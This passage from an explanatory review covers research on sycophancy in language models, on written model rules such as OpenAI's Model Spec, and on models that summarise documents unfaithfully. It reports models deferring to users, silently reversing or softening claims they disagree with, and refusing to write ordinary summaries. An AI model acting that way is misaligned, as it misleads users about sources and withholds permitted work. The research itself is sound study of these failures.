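Larger commercial models show a similar link. In the paper on in-context updating, Shapira and colleagues measured how often models adopted a suggested answer that differed from their own. Half of the suggestions were wrong, and the other half corrected the model's mistake. When the suggestions came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 per cent of them and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 per cent. When the same suggestions came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert, Opus adopted 27 per cent and Sonnet 98 per cent. Opus looks much less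 sycophantic because it adopted fewer of the user's suggestions, but it also adopted fewer from trustworthy sources, and the source made less difference to its answers than to Sonnet's.

System prompts against sycophancy mentioned only the user, but they also made the models less willing to follow trustworthy sources. The declines in deference to the user and to those sources were closely correlated (0.87). Telling a model that only an independent grader would see its answer barely changed how much the user's false belief swayed it. This fits the view that deference is a form of ordinary updating, and suggests that training a model not to please people may miss part of the cause.

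*Room to Reconsider* (2026) suggests that the balance also depends on how much a model can write before it answers. The paper counts both the wrong answers that models fix after a challenge and the right ones they abandon. It concludes that even an uninformative challenge can lead a model to correct itself usefully if it can reason before answering. However, Beigi and colleagues found that prompting older models to reason step by step often made them more sycophantic.

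### Written rules

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's main document of this kind is the Model Spec. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, the February 2025 version includes the rules "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic", along with guidelines to state assumptions and highlight possible misalignments.

Two months later, with the rule against sycophancy in place, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (March 2026) published a set of tests for how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec. They describe the Spec as a "north star" towards which the company keeps adjusting its systems, so a rule in it states an aim and does not guarantee the behaviour.

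Tests like these can show how often a model follows a rule, but not whether the rule causes that behaviour. Finding that out requires training the same model with different rules, which the Meta experiment with AI judges did on a small scale. It showed that written principles can affect behaviour when they determine the reward, although in that case they increased unwarranted agreement.

### Corrections that nobody sees

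A model can also overcorrect without telling the user. Suppose someone asks for a summary of a leaflet that claims antibiotics cure flu. A good reply would report the claim and could add that it is false. If the summary says the leaflet warns against antibiotics, the medical advice is right, but the user is misled about what the leaflet says.

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested for this with 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair were identical except that one made a claim the model would accept and the other a conflicting claim. The researchers asked models to summarise each document and counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim as written, with or without a separate disclaimer. Every model was less faithful to the documents it disagreed with, by 4 to 32 percentage points. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reported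 the conflicting claim faithfully in 67 per cent of cases.

Models differed in how they departed from the text. On conflicting documents about health, science and social bias, Claude refused to write the summary in 47 per cent of cases, so the user could at least see that something was wrong. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 reversed the claim without saying so in 6 per cent of summaries after supervised fine-tuning and in 47 per cent after preference-based training. Its share of faithful summaries fell from 91 to 36 per cent between the two stages.

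The smaller Tülu 3, with 8 billion parameters, also became much less faithful during preference-based training, with its gap growing from 6 to 26 points. Blank and colleagues had found that the same stage made Tülu 3 slightly less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Training may have taught the model to rely more on what it had already learned than on the text in its prompt, which would explain both changes, but neither team tested this. That tendency would help when a user is mistaken but do harm when someone needs an accurate summary.

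Whether a silent change counts as a success also depends on the test. *Knowing but Not Correcting* counted silently fixing a car's launch date as a correction. The user wanted facts about the car and had got the date wrong, so a silent fix is easier to defend there than when someone asks what a document says and needs to know its mistakes too.

The documents in the main experiment were artificial and presented each claim as the conclusion of a large study. When the researchers used 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, silent reversals almost disappeared, occurring in 2 of 4,592 replies. The models still misreported 37 to 46 per cent of the posts when asked directly for a summary, usually by making the claims sound less certain.

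Zahraei and colleagues suspect that models learn this behaviour from preference data in which faithful summaries of objectionable claims are marked as the worse answers. Their measurements only partly support this. The reward model for Tülu 3 still scored the faithful summary higher in 79 per cent of pairs on safety topics, compared with 97 per cent on subjective ones. Removing the safety examples from training made the model more faithful on those topics, but narrowed the overall gap only from 21.8 to 20.2 points.

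An instruction to report the source faithfully helped most of the 15 models but made five worse. One was Gemma 3 12B, which had often reported a claim and then added a disclaimer, as a good reply should. The instruction prohibited adding any opinion or judgement, which ruled out these disclaimers, and the model's share of faithful summaries fell by 26 percentage points on documents about social bias.

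Changing the preference data worked better. The researchers rebuilt the pairs so that faithful summaries of conflicting documents were preferred, then repeated only the preference-based training stage. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.
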